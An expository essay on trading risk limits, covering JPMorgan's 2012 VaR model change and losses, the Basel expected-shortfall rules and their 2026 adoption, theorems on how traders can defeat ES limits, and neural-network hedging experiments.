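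On January 23, the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and its chief risk officer raised the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month. Both answered the request with "I approve". The office also got a higher temporary limit of $105 million and soon exceeded that too. Its risk officer in London was not alarmed, because he expected the new model to take effect the following Monday: "Limit issues should therefore cease". The bank approved the model that Monday, January 30, and applied it from January 27.

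| Date in 2012 | VaR under the old model ($ million) | VaR under the new model ($ million) | The office's limit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 9 | 88 | not yet in use | 95 |
| January 27 | 132 | 66 | 105 (temporary) |
| April 6 | 192 | 68 | 95 |

By April, this office's VaR under the old model would have been well above the limit for the entire bank. Managers had discussed lowering the office's limit to $70 million to match the new model, but never did. The lower limit might not have stopped the traders anyway, since they showed a VaR of $68 million in early April.

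With room under the limit, the traders switched from net buyers of insurance to net sellers. Selling it brought in regular premiums, which helped cover the losses they had been making since January. The net face value of the portfolio tripled, from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March. Bruno Iksil, one of the traders, later wrote that in January the need to reduce VaR and risk-weighted assets had kept him from selling as much insurance as he wanted.

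JPMorgan's old VaR limit had partly worked. At UBS, a position could grow by tens of billions of dollars with little effect on VaR, but at JPMorgan VaR rose with the position and exceeded the limit, and the chief executive learned of the breach. If the bank had then made the traders cut their positions, as it sometimes did after a breach, it would have limited the losses and might have prevented them.

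The head of the office stopped the trading on March 23, but the existing positions kept losing money. Losses reached at least $6.2 billion by the end of 2012, three times what the portfolio had earned in its first five years.

### The spreadsheets

Patrick Hagan, the office's chief mathematician, built the new model, though he had never designed a VaR model before. He also ran it, typing data into several spreadsheets every trading day, often for hours. He said he never received the money for a database that would feed in the data automatically. JPMorgan's Model Review Group, which had to approve such models, called the process "error prone" but approved the model on condition that the office automate the work. Nobody checked whether the office did so.

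The calculation mishandled correlations and hazard rates (the likelihood that a borrower will default in a given period). In its January 2013 report on the losses, the bank's task force concluded that an error probably muted volatility "by a factor of two". For example, if a portfolio's value typically moves by $40 million a day and the moves are normally distributed, its 95% VaR is 1.65 × 40 = $66 million. If the spreadsheet records the typical move as $20 million, VaR falls to $33 million, though the portfolio is just as risky.

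Halving volatility would be enough to explain the fall in reported VaR, but the two models also differed in design. Hagan said he had never fully understood the old model, so he did not know exactly why his own gave lower figures. He noticed the faulty results only in April or May, and the bank went back to the old model in May.

A measure that included the size of the worst losses would have suffered from the same mistake. JPMorgan's "95% VaR" was in fact the average of the worst 33 of the past 264 daily results, according to the bank's lead examiner at the OCC. That is an expected shortfall over the worst 12.5% of days, which almost equals the 95% VaR for a normal distribution. Halving the daily losses used in the calculation would also halve their average.

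### The other warnings

VaR was one of several measures that showed the portfolio's growth. A simpler one, called CS01, estimated the loss if the price of default insurance rose by one basis point, or 0.01% of the insured amount a year. The limit was $5 million. The portfolio exceeded it on January 6 and was more than 1,000% over it by mid-April. It stayed above the limit until May, when the bank dropped the limit as no longer valid.

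The traders and risk managers thought, with some reason, that this measure was misleading. It assumes that every insurance price moves by the same amount, when prices for shaky companies usually move much more than prices for sound ones. If they move five times as much, a trader can balance a gain of $1 million per basis point on shaky companies with a loss of $5 million per basis point on sound ones. CS01 will then show a net loss of $4 million per basis point, even though the portfolio is roughly hedged. But this flaw did not justify ignoring an excess that kept growing for months. The hedge works only while the two groups of prices keep their usual relationship, and a bigger portfolio loses more when that relationship changes.

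Another warning came from the Comprehensive Risk Measure, which estimates how much a portfolio could lose over a year in highly stressed markets, at 99% confidence. The estimate was about $2 billion on January 4, $3.1 billion later in January and $6.3 billion on February 22. Peter Weiland, the office's chief market risk officer, told Martin-Artajo that the new figures looked "like garbage". The head of the bank's modelling group replied that his model had not changed, and that the whole increase from $3.1 billion came from $33 billion of positions the traders had added.

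Weiland later testified that the $6.3 billion figure had turned out to be accurate, as the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs noted in its letter. Its closeness to the final loss of $6.2 billion was partly luck, because the measure describes a very bad year and credit markets in 2012 were fairly calm. The tripling in seven weeks was a more useful signal, and managers learned of it in early March, before the traders made some of their largest trades.

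Hagan first criticized this model's mathematics and then looked for a way around it. The bank applied the Comprehensive Risk Measure to some of the office's trades and a different capital model to the rest. On March 21 he proposed dividing the trades between the two models to get the lowest total. He saw this as "finding the best results of an immensely arbitrary and complicated formula". Colleagues phoned to warn him not to put such ideas in emails. Weiland joked that Hagan must see it all as an interesting maths problem. The bank then let Hagan choose the initial split, provided the trades stayed where he had put them.

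### Why the office wanted a lower figure

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that a key motive for the new VaR model was to produce lower figures. It relied on the December plan and on the January emails, which describe the model as the way to end the breach. In March, Martin-Artajo said the office had dealt with VaR by getting "the model changed". An OCC expert told the subcommittee it was "no coincidence" that the bank introduced the new model while the traders were adding positions.

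JPMorgan denied that it had changed the model to give the traders more room to take risk. It said the office had worked on the change for more than a year to comply with new Basel rules. According to the bank's task force, Hagan believed that the old model overstated risk, as did the trader who gave him the job and the office's risk managers. But the task force accepted that the office had pressured the Model Review Group, which may have been "more willing to overlook the operational flaws" as a result.

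The dates support part of each account. Hagan developed the model in the autumn of 2011, so the January breach cannot be why it was designed, though it does explain the hurry to approve it. The wish for lower figures also came before the breach, since Hagan said he was told in 2011 that related models should reduce risk-weighted assets.

The belief that VaR was too high had some basis. Hagan pointed out that JPMorgan's losses had not exceeded its 95% VaR on any day in the previous year, whereas an accurate VaR would have been exceeded on about 12 days. This resembles the overly cautious VaR figures at American and Canadian banks before the crisis. But the result covered the whole bank, so it is weak evidence about one portfolio of credit derivatives.

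The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations acknowledged that wanting a lower figure did not necessarily conflict with wanting a more accurate one, because the office thought its trades were safer than the models implied. People who are sure a number is too high have little reason to look for mistakes when it falls. Hagan had written that his method was conservative and would generally give a higher VaR. When investigators told him it had halved the figure on its first day, he mouthed "wow". If his surprise was genuine, he did not set out to halve VaR, and the error survived because nobody who saw the result wanted to question it.

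The traders' valuations of their positions are stronger evidence of concealment. In July 2012 JPMorgan concluded that these valuations were too high and added $660 million to the portfolio's first-quarter losses, bringing them to about $1.4 billion. Overstating values hides losses that have already happened, which makes the traders' good faith harder to assume but does not show that they knew the VaR figure was wrong. Several former London employees refused to speak to the subcommittee, which could not compel them because they lived abroad.

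A routine check could have exposed the problem, whatever the motive. JPMorgan normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months before relying on it. This time it did not compare the two sets of results, so nobody had to explain why one model showed a third as much risk as the other.

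## Basel's replacement of VaR with expected shortfall

In 2012, the year of JPMorgan's losses, the Basel Committee proposed basing capital for trading risk on expected shortfall (ES) instead of VaR. It adopted the new rules, known as the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), in January 2016 and revised them in 2019. Under these rules, a bank that uses its own model calculates 97.5% ES, which is its average loss across the worst 2.5% of outcomes.

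If a portfolio's results follow a normal distribution, the change makes almost no difference: the 97.5% ES is 2.34 standard deviations and the 99% VaR is 2.33. The gap opens when rare losses are much larger than a normal distribution implies. The put seller's position described earlier earns $10,000 on 99.5% of days and loses $1.5 million on the rest, and its 99% VaR shows no loss. Its worst 2.5% of days consist of the 0.5% on which it fails and another 2% on which it earns the usual profit, so

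97.5% ES = (0.5% × $1,500,000 − 2% × $10,000) / 2.5% = $292,000.

A hundred positions that fail together have an ES of $29.2 million. A VaR limit allows any number of them, while an ES limit of $1 million allows three. ES solves the simplest version of the problem for a bank that knows the 0.5% figure.

### A stress year, scarce prices and a test for each desk

UBS calculated its VaR from five years of rising markets. The Basel rules now require banks to calculate ES for a year of stress, the twelve months that would have been worst for the bank's present portfolio in a record going back to at least 2007. Many prices have no record that long, so the bank calculates the stressed ES from the risks that do, then multiplies it by the ratio of the recent ES for all its risks to the recent ES for the long-record risks alone. For example, if the long-record risks have an ES of $60 million in the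 stress year and $24 million in recent markets, and all the bank's risks together have a recent ES of $30 million, the scaled figure is $60 million × 30/24 = $75 million.

The scaling assumes that newer risks worsen in a crisis in the same proportion as older ones. A new kind of security whose price has hardly moved adds nothing to the recent ES, so it adds nothing to the scaled figure either. UBS's super-senior slices looked like this until mid-2007. (The rules now bar internal models for securitisations, so such a slice would get a charge set by formula. The next new product might not.)

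A separate rule covers risks with little data. For each risk factor (a price or rate in its model), a bank must find enough verifiable prices over twelve months. If a factor fails this test, the bank removes it from the ES calculation and instead holds capital against a stress scenario for that factor. Banks see this rule as a key obstacle to using their own models, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), a set of temporary changes to the EU's version of the rules. Until the end of 2029, the changes let a factor with only two verifiable prices stay in the ES calculation. In return, the bank must assume a longer time to sell or hedge the position, of at least 250 days divided by the number of verifiable prices (50 days for a factor with five). Counting prices is a sensible way to check whether an instrument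 trades, but it doesn't show how the price behaves in a crash, since a security can trade at face value every week until it collapses.

Each trading desk must also pass a profit-and-loss attribution test. The test compares daily changes in value from the risk model with those from the pricing model, which is usually more detailed. Taleb's trader, who bet on the difference between two bonds that the risk system treated as one, would probably fail because the risk model would show no change on days when the pricing model showed a gain or a loss. A desk that fails must use the standardised approach, in which supervisors set the formula.

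The European Commission found that several desks have failed the test for reasons that may have nothing to do with a bad model, so the test will not affect capital in the EU until the end of 2029. Hedging is one plausible reason. If a desk's positions nearly cancel out, its remaining profit or loss is small, and minor differences between the two models can exceed it. Wilkes (2026) reports in *EBA could release FRTB recommendations before year-end* that European officials are considering further changes to the test, which came up at a workshop in October.

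### Adoption in late 2026

Canada and Japan have put the new rules into force. The EU, the UK and the US have not yet done so.

| | Standardised approach | Internal models using ES |
|---|---|---|
| EU | January 1, 2027, with relief until the end of 2029 | the same |
| UK | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| US | proposed in March 2026, no start date | the same |

The EU, the UK and the US are waiting for one another. The EU postponed the rules twice because it feared that its banks would have to hold more capital than their American competitors. The UK delayed its rules on internal models for a similar reason, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA consults on adjustments to its market risk internal model approach* (2026). In the US, the lack of a deadline makes it hard for banks' risk teams to get the money and staff to prepare, according to Bautzer and Wilkes's *One thing missing from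 US Basel III proposal* (2026).

Under the European act of June 2026, the new rules formally start on time, but banks get temporary relief, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments had up to six months to veto. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) describes the act as a three-year delay. Any bank whose requirement would rise may scale it back to the level under the previous rules, Basel 2.5, which rely on VaR. If a bank used a VaR model under Basel 2.5 and chooses this option, VaR will continue to determine its capital until the end of 2029. Wilkes (2026) reported on December 3, in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, that the Commission was still working on permanent reforms.

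Even where the rules apply, few desks may end up using ES to calculate capital. A bank can choose the standardised approach for everything, in which case it usually needs more capital but avoids the tests. UBS and the Bank of Montreal, both already under the new rules, have done so (Wood, 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*). Risk managers expect the latest reforms to bring only a small increase in the use of internal models, on a limited number of desks (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*). A bank can still use ES or VaR for its internal trading limits, however its capital requirement is calculated.

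### A theorem about traders with limited liability

Armstrong and Brigo asked whether an ES limit would restrain a trader who cares less and less about each extra dollar of loss. Limited liability produces this attitude, but psychologists have also found it in people without that protection, who often avoid risk when ahead and seek it when behind. Formally, for all large losses x, the trader's utility stays above −c|x|^η for some c > 0 and some η between 0 and 1, so doubling a loss less than doubles the upper bound on how much it can hurt the trader.

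The theorem assumes that a trader can buy or sell any pattern of gains and losses, and that the price of a dollar in the worst states of the world, divided by the probability of those states, has no upper bound. Under these conditions, the trader can get as close as he likes to the highest satisfaction his utility function allows, even if the bank imposes an ES limit, however tight. The same is true of VaR, since a 97.5% ES limit is at least as strict as a VaR limit of the same size at the same level.

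The proof uses a position with only two outcomes. Suppose the bank permits a 97.5% ES of $1 million, and the trader wants to gain $10 million with probability 99.9%. The worst 2.5% of outcomes then include 2.4% in which he gains $10 million, and these gains count against the loss in the average. If X is the loss in the remaining 0.1%, in millions of dollars, the limit allows

(0.1% × X − 2.4% × 10) / 2.5% = 1, so X = 265.

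A position that can lose $265 million therefore fits under a limit of $1 million. If the measure counted those gains as zero, it would be $10.6 million.

The trader can also make the loss rarer and larger. If its probability is 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the limit allows a loss of about $27.5 billion. Suppose his distress is the square root of the loss in millions of dollars. His average distress then falls from 0.016 (0.1% × √265) to 0.0017, although the possible loss is about a hundred times larger. By making the loss even rarer and larger, he can make his average distress as small as he likes, and he can do the same for a gain of $100 million or $1 billion.

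### What buyers must pay for the loss

Nobody hands a trader $10 million with probability 99.9% for nothing. He gets it by selling protection against the rare event, and the price has to be high enough. Suppose buyers pay m times the fair price, so that protection worth $1 in a state with probability α costs mα. Leave out interest, call the gain G, the loss X and the permitted shortfall S, and write p for the 2.5%. The position costs the trader nothing if

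(1 − mα) × G = mα × X.

The ES limit allows X = [pS + (p − α)G] / α. Putting this into the first equation and simplifying gives

m = (1/p) × G / (G + S) = 40 × G / (G + S).

The probability α no longer appears, so making the loss rarer does not lower the price the trader needs. For a gain of $10 million and a permitted shortfall of $1 million, buyers must pay 36 times the fair price. As the gain grows, the multiple approaches 40.

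| Price of protection, as a multiple of the fair price | Largest gain at no cost under a $1 million ES limit |
|---|---|
| 1 | $26,000 |
| 1.3 (the put seller's position) | $34,000 |
| 10 | $333,000 |
| 20 | $1 million |
| 36.4 | $10 million |
| 39 | $39 million |
| 40 or more | no ceiling |

A trader can exploit a VaR limit without any such mispricing. At a fair price, a trader can gain $10 million with probability 99.9% by accepting a 0.1% chance of losing $9.99 billion. The 99% VaR of this position shows no loss, while its 97.5% ES is $390 million. The average profit is zero, so an honest trader maximising average profit would have no reason to take the position, but a trader paid 5% of profits and bearing no share of losses would expect to earn about $500,000.

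At 36 times the fair price, honest traders would want the position too, because it costs nothing and gains $9.7 million on average. The ES limit can therefore fail even when traders take large losses into account. *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2020) cites earlier research in which someone who simply maximises expected return under such a limit can always do better by taking a larger position.

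They trace the failure to positive homogeneity, one of the four properties of a coherent risk measure, which means that doubling every position doubles the measured risk. A position that gains $10 million with probability 99.9% and loses $240 million otherwise has a 97.5% ES of zero. A thousand copies can lose $240 billion, and their ES is still zero. ES is also subadditive, so a combined portfolio's ES can't exceed the sum of its parts' ES. This property allows diversification to lower measured risk, but it also means a trader can add all thousand copies to an existing portfolio without raising its ES. Other coherent measures could have the same problem whenever the market offers a position with large possible losses but zero measured risk.

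### Black–Scholes and the market for index options

How likely is a multiple of 40? In the Black–Scholes model, the standard textbook model of option prices, a share's returns follow a normal distribution and investors demand extra return for bearing risk. The extra yearly return per unit of volatility is the market price of risk, here 0.4. For an outcome z standard deviations below the average after T years, the ratio of price to probability is

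exp(0.4 × √T × z − 0.4² × T / 2).

This ratio grows without bound as z increases, so the theorem applies, but at ordinary scales the textbook market does not have the prices the theorem needs. Over ten trading days, T is 0.04 and √T is 0.2, so the ratio reaches 40 only when 0.08z − 0.0032 equals the natural logarithm of 40, which is 3.69. That makes z about 46. For an index with a volatility of 20% a year, a move of 46 standard deviations is a fall of about 84% in two weeks. Its probability under the model has more than 460 zeros after the decimal point, and the trader would have to promise a correspondingly enormous loss.

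A market with no options, where all assets have normally distributed returns, gives even less cause for worry. Armstrong and Brigo find that a 99% ES limit fails in such a market only if some portfolio earns an extra return of at least 2.67 standard deviations over the period. For a 97.5% limit, the threshold is 2.34 standard deviations, which over ten days corresponds to a yearly Sharpe ratio of nearly 12. By comparison, Lo's simulated put seller, whose record looked superb, had a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.94.

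They also tested real prices. For each day of the week of February 10, 2014, they collected the bid and ask prices of all exchange-traded S&P 500 options that expired on March 22. They then used a computer to search for portfolios that cost nothing, had no measured ES and could make a profit. The search needs a model of where the index might end up. They tried a GARCH model fitted to past returns and a combination of two normal distributions fitted to the option prices.

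Such portfolios existed on all five days with both models. Averaging a smaller share of outcomes makes an ES limit stricter, but the limit failed at every share from 0.39% upwards, including Basel's 2.5%, and on some days even at 0.01%. Armstrong (2019), in *Expected shortfall is ineffective against tail-risk seekers*, attributes this to the wide range of options on the index, which lets a trader build almost any pattern of gains and losses.

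These results cover one market for one week, and the strictest of them are fragile. The GARCH model used a million simulated outcomes, so 0.01% of them is only a hundred. Two runs for February 10 gave different thresholds, one below 0.01% and the other 0.19%. If a put's strike lies below every simulated price, selling it appears to be riskless profit. The limit should have been hard to defeat under the second model, because Armstrong and Brigo fitted that model to market prices and then treated its probabilities as real-world probabilities. The limit failed anyway, probably because the fitted curve falls faster in the far tail than actual option prices do.

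A more practical danger than the 46 standard deviations is that the bank's model may understate the failure rate. The multiple that matters for the limit is the price divided by the probability in that model. At the true failure rate of 0.5%, the put seller's buyers pay only about 1.3 times the fair price. If the model puts the rate at 0.01%, the measured multiple is 66 and the position's ES becomes a gain of about $4,000. ES becomes a gain whenever the modelled rate is below about one day in 6,000, or once in 24 years. A desk could then hold any number of these positions under any ES limit, as it could under VaR.

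An honest firm could easily underestimate tail risk. AIG's executives treated the probability of default on super-senior slices as zero, so any premium exceeded what they thought the protection was worth. Anyone who optimises against expected shortfall, including a programmer who trains a neural network to minimise it, will be drawn to positions whose tail risk the model underestimates.

Armstrong and Brigo concede that their assumption of a complete market is unrealistic, and expect the theorem's "infinitely bad" positions to be only very bad in practice. They still argue that risk managers who rely on ES should be able to explain which features of real markets make it work. One partial answer is the cost of protection, but risk managers usually set limits without looking at market prices. Another is that buyers of protection have their own limits. A buyer should hesitate to pay for $265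 million of cover from a firm with $100 million of capital, though AIG's customers hesitated only briefly.

### Enforcing the limit at every moment

The theorem, like Basak and Shapiro's model, applies the limit to the outcome on a single date. In *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators*, Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020) instead have a risk manager check the portfolio continuously. The trader has limited liability and can invest only in one stock and a riskless bond. The manager calculates the possible loss over a short window, assuming that the amount invested stays the same.

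If the share price does not jump, the limit becomes a cap on the amount invested, like the constantly recomputed VaR limit described earlier. For a share with a volatility of 20% and an extra return of 8% a year, a ten-day 97.5% ES limit of $1 million lets the trader hold at most about $11 million of shares. The cap prevents him from reproducing the two-outcome position by trading, because that would require enormous holdings whenever the price was near the threshold shortly before the end.

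The limit works if the share's Sharpe ratio is below a critical value, which depends on the cut-off and the length of the window. For 97.5% ES over ten days, that value is nearly 12, as in the market without options, so almost any real share is below it. The size of the limit affects only how high the cap is, not whether the limit works. Armstrong and colleagues show that when the ES limit works, it has exactly the same effect as a simple ceiling on the amount invested. A VaR limit works just as well here, and so would something close to the notional limits that banks used before VaR.

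An ES limit reduces how much the trader gambles, but he still wants to gamble. When the share earns no extra return, he invests the maximum whenever he is losing or is ahead by less than a certain amount, and sells everything once he has gained enough. In another example, where the share returns 15% a year with a volatility of 25%, loosening the limit always makes the trader better off. A risk-averse manager also benefits at first, because a cautious holding in a good share is worth having. But once the ES limit exceeds about 130% of the starting capital, which lets the trader hold about six times that capital in shares, the manager would rather he did not trade at all.

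Continuous checks fail again once the trader can buy derivatives. He doesn't have to build the two-outcome position by trading shares, so he doesn't need the huge holdings. He buys a derivative whose ES is well below the limit. If the market moves against him and the ES approaches the limit, he replaces the derivative with one whose loss is rarer and larger, which lowers the ES. Armstrong and colleagues prove that he will almost surely need to do this only a finite number of times. The strategy resembles a gambler doubling the stake after every loss, except that each new bet passes the risk check. He still has to find buyers at the necessary prices, so the doubts about 46 standard deviations also apply here.

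The EU's temporary relief lets banks calculate expected shortfall for capital requirements weekly instead of daily. Desks can still check their own trading limits every day.

### Giving large losses more weight

The second remedy replaces ES with a utility function that represents the risk manager's dislike of losses. Armstrong and Brigo suggest one that ignores gains and raises each loss to a power greater than one. With a power of two, the bank limits the average squared loss, and doubling a position quadruples that average.

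Suppose the bank sets this limit so that a position with a 2.5% chance of losing $1 million just meets it. With losses measured in millions of dollars, the limit on the average squared loss is then 2.5% × 1² = 0.025. A position with a 0.1% chance of loss can therefore lose at most √(0.025/0.001) = $5 million. The table shows how much the trader can gain at no cost when buyers pay 40 times the fair price, the multiple at which the ES limit stops working.

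| Chance of the loss | Largest loss permitted | Gain at no cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $5 million | $208,000 |
| 0.001% | $50 million | $20,000 |
| 0.00001% | $500 million | $2,000 |

Under the expected-shortfall limit, making the loss rarer reduces the gain. In the ten-day Black–Scholes market, where the price of protection has no upper bound, the limit lets a trader raise at most about $159,000 by selling protection of any kind. Armstrong and Brigo prove that, in a market with a finite number of instruments and no trading costs, such a limit fails only if someone can make a profit without risk.

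The squared-loss limit is also less sensitive to a bad model than the ES limit. At the put seller's true failure rate of 0.5%, it would let a desk hold one position. If the bank's model estimated the rate at 0.01%, the desk could hold ten. That is a serious error, but the ES limit would set no ceiling at all under the same estimate. If the model gives the loss zero probability, the squared-loss limit sets no ceiling either.

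The main practical objection is that somebody has to choose the function. Executives can picture an average loss of $1 million on the worst days, but few could say what average squared loss they would accept. A squared-loss limit also constrains large banks more than small ones. A bank with twice the positions needs twice the limit under a coherent measure, which looks fair, but four times the limit if losses are squared. Armstrong and Brigo welcome this, arguing that a larger institution should be able to manage risk better and should face stricter limits as it grows. For derivatives traders, Armstrong and colleagues also suggest stress tests, which do not depend on a probability but work only if someone thinks of the right scenario.

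### Estimating and backtesting ES

A year of 250 trading days contains about six in the worst 2.5%, so the ES estimate depends on a few days. The put seller's position has a true ES of $292,000. A bank that estimated it from only the past year's results would get one of these figures.

| Failures in the past 250 days | Chance of this record | Estimated 97.5% ES |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | none (a gain of $10,000) |
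| One | 36% | $232,000 |
| Two | 22% | $473,000 |
| Three or more | 13% | $715,000 or more |

More than a quarter of the time, the bank would see no risk in the position and could hold any number of such positions. If the two-outcome position's 0.1% chance of loss applied each day, the record would contain no loss in 78% of years. Basel's stress year helps if the position would have failed in 2008 or another known crisis, but a trader building positions to fit the limit can choose ones that would not have failed in those crises.

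ES forecasts are also harder to check afterwards than VaR forecasts, which can be checked by counting breaches. For ES, the supervisor has to judge whether the average of a few large losses is too large to fit the forecast, and a single extreme day can determine the result.

Statisticians have added the more theoretical objection that ES, unlike VaR, is not "elicitable" on its own. A quantity is elicitable if some scoring rule rewards the correct forecast of it. The average is elicitable, for example, because a weather forecaster penalized by the squared error of each temperature forecast does best by reporting the true average. Without such a rule for ES, two banks' ES forecasts cannot be compared directly by score. Later work showed that VaR and ES are elicitable as a pair.

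Armstrong and Brigo summarise a then-ongoing debate about backtesting ES. Danielsson argued in 2011 that any backtest of ES is much less reliable than one of VaR. Acerbi and Szekely replied in 2014 that ES can be backtested, while Davis maintained in 2016 that VaR is easier to verify. The lack of a scoring rule seems the weaker objection, since a bank can report both figures. The shortage of extreme days is more serious, and changing the test does not remove it.

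The Basel Committee's solution was to set capital requirements with expected shortfall and keep VaR for backtests. A desk must stop using its own model if, within a year, its losses exceed its 99% VaR on more than 12 days or its 97.5% VaR on more than 30. The put seller's position averages 1.25 breaches a year at either level.

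## Neural networks trained to hedge

A bank that has sold an option can offset most of the risk by trading the underlying asset. Since 2019, researchers have trained neural networks to decide how much of the asset to hold. The training often minimises expected shortfall (ES), which machine-learning papers call conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). Bonuses and job security don't influence a network's decisions, so these experiments help separate the effects of a risk measure from those of a trader's pay.

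### From delta hedging to deep hedging

Suppose a share index stands at 100 and a bank sells a three-month call option, which gives the buyer the right to buy the index at 100. The bank receives a premium of 3.16. It owes 10 if the index ends at 110 and nothing if the index ends below 100.

The traditional way to protect the bank is delta hedging. An option's delta is how much its price rises when the index rises by 1. Delta starts at roughly 0.5 here, so the bank holds about half a unit of the index. The bank buys more as the index rises and delta moves towards 1, and sells as the index falls and delta moves towards 0. Lo's second fund used the same technique to take on the risk of having sold a put, whereas the bank uses it to remove the risk of having sold a call. The hedge cancels the option exactly in the textbook market, with constant volatility and continuous trading at no cost, but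 leaves an error in real markets.

Deep hedging replaces the delta formula with a neural network. A computer simulates many price paths, and on each simulated day the network takes in the current price, the volatility and the time left, and outputs a position. When the option expires, the program computes the hedging error

ξ = max(S − K, 0) − V,

where S is the final price, K the strike and V the final value of the hedging portfolio. A positive error is a loss. The program computes a risk measure of the errors across a batch of paths, adjusts the network slightly in the direction that lowers it, and moves on to the next batch. This lets the network allow for trading costs and changing volatility, which the textbook formula ignores. But training favours any position that lowers the measure, whether or not it hedges the option.

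### Eight networks and one call option

François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?*, tested how much this matters, using the call option above. They simulated the index with a GARCH model in which volatility rises most after the index falls, fitted to S&P 500 data from 2016 to 2020. The simulated index gained about 0.06% a day on average, or roughly 15% a year. Each network trained on 400,000 paths of 63 trading days, in batches of 1,000, and could borrow at most 100, the starting price of one unit of the index.

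They trained eight networks, each to minimise ES at a different level. ES at the 95% level is the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, while ES at the 1% level averages everything except the best 1%. The table gives the results on 100,000 new paths. A negative ES means the averaged outcomes made a profit overall. The extra profit is the average amount the network's positions earned beyond the delta hedge.

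| ES level | ES of the network's error | ES of the delta hedge's error | Average extra profit | Rank correlation with delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1.92 | −0.55 | 1.37 | −0.27 |
| 5% | −1.85 | −0.50 | 1.37 | −0.27 |
| 10% | −1.77 | −0.44 | 1.37 | −0.27 |
| 20% | −1.58 | −0.32 | 1.37 | −0.27 |
| 50% | −0.61 | 0.18 | 1.37 | −0.27 |
| 85% | 1.51 | 1.63 | −0.04 | 0.94 |
| 90% | 2.06 | 2.18 | −0.23 | 0.96 |
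| 95% | 3.10 | 3.22 | −0.37 | 0.97 |

At levels of 50% and below, the networks had almost stopped hedging. Their extra positions had a high average profit and a fat left tail of potential extreme losses. All five earned nearly the same extra profit, which suggests that each held as much of the index as the borrowing cap allowed. The 100 of borrowed money and the 3.16 premium would buy about 1.03 units. A trader who stays at the cap holds roughly that amount whatever the price does, which would explain why the positions had so little relation to delta.

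Owning one unit of the index and selling a call with a strike of 100 produces the same profits and losses as selling a put with the same strike. If the five networks did hold the maximum position, training had turned a hedge into a put seller's position. Before interest and dividends, that position would gain about 3.5 if the index ended at 110 and lose about 12 if it ended at 85. Delta hedging lost an average of 3.2 in its worst 5% of outcomes.

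ES at a low level averages over nearly all outcomes, so minimising it is almost the same as maximising average profit. The experiment therefore tests a choice of objective, not directly a 99% VaR limit. Such a limit might well have prevented this bet, because a put with its strike at the current price loses money often enough to raise VaR.

At 85% and above, the networks followed the delta hedge closely and reduced ES by 4% to 8%. Their extra positions lost a little on average, as buying insurance does. François and colleagues conclude that a suitable risk measure keeps a network from speculating. They also suggest measures that give no credit for gains, as Armstrong and Brigo's squared-loss limit does, but expect these to make hedging less profitable.

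The good result at 95% applies to a fairly safe setting. The network could trade only the index and cash, and its simulated market had normally distributed daily shocks and no sudden crashes. It could not sell puts with strikes far below the market, the positions that make Armstrong and Brigo's theorem about expected shortfall a practical worry.

### Where the extra position comes from

Researchers at JPMorgan and Imperial College London had described the problem three years earlier. In *Deep Hedging*, Buehler, Murray and colleagues (2021) pointed out that the S&P 500 had risen for ten years, so a machine trained on that history would learn that "selling puts and being long the market is a winning strategy". In a companion paper, Buehler and colleagues accept that selling puts is profitable on average for someone who can survive the occasional large loss. They object that the network relies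 too heavily on an uncertain estimate of that profit and adds a bet on the profit to the hedge.

Horikawa and Nakagawa (2024), in *Relationship between deep hedging and delta hedging*, proved that in an idealised market the network's position is exactly the delta hedge plus such a bet. They assumed no trading costs and a market in which delta hedging reproduces the option perfectly. Write Z for the option's payoff, p for its starting price and G(Δ) for the trading gains from delta hedging, so that Z = p + G(Δ). A network that holds δ instead of Δ ends with

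p + G(δ) − Z = G(δ) − G(Δ) = G(δ − Δ).

The option drops out of the problem, leaving only the gain on the extra position δ − Δ. The best extra position is therefore the one the network would take if it had no option to hedge.

In the main test, the share grew by 5% a year with a volatility of 20%. The network minimised entropic risk, which weights losses exponentially. It earned more on average than delta hedging but had a large tail risk. The share price was only 1, so the amounts at stake were small, and a loss of 0.2 was penalised only about 2.1 times as heavily as a loss of 0.1. The risk measure was therefore again close to a plain average.

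When Horikawa and Nakagawa switched to ES over the worst half of outcomes, the network stayed near the delta hedge, even when the share price grew by 20% a year. This seems to contradict the 50% row in the table above. The results probably differ because the GARCH market has no perfect hedge. The extra position there had a 50% ES of 0.07 on its own, slightly worse than doing nothing, so adding it to a perfect hedge would have raised the ES. But the delta hedge was imperfect, with an ES of 0.18, and adding the position lowered the total to −0.61.

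Buehler and colleagues propose removing the average profit before training the hedge. They first train a network to trade for profit, with no option position to hedge. They then reweight the simulated paths, giving less weight to paths where this strategy gained and more to paths where it lost, so that no strategy makes an average profit after costs. For the put seller's position described earlier, reweighting would raise the chance of failure from 0.5% to the break-even rate of 0.66%.

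François and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because the 50% network's bet did not meet the formal definition of the opportunities that the method removes. Their doubt seems too strong, since the reweighting removes the average profit of every strategy, including that bet. A more serious weakness is that reweighting cannot add a crash that the simulator never produces.

### Hedging networks since 2025

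Later work mostly adds a second control alongside the risk measure. In *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface*, François, Gauthier and colleagues (2025) let the network trade an option as well as the index. They warn that networks can learn to double up after losses, so they penalise the probability that the hedge ever falls behind by more than its starting value. Like VaR, this penalty ignores how large the shortfall is, but the main objective still measures the size of the final error.

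Ahmadi and Godin (2025), in *Learning to Hedge Swaptions*, trained networks to hedge options on interest-rate swaps and found that each did best on the measure it was trained to minimise. With one hedging instrument, the network trained on squared error had a typical error of 0.86% of face value, compared with 1.28% for the one trained on ES. But in the worst 1% of outcomes, the network trained on squared error lost an average of 2.28%, and the one trained on ES lost 1.57%. Ahmadi and Godin also capped position sizes, as a trading desk would, but only after training, because including the caps made training less stable. The networks therefore never learned to hedge within them.

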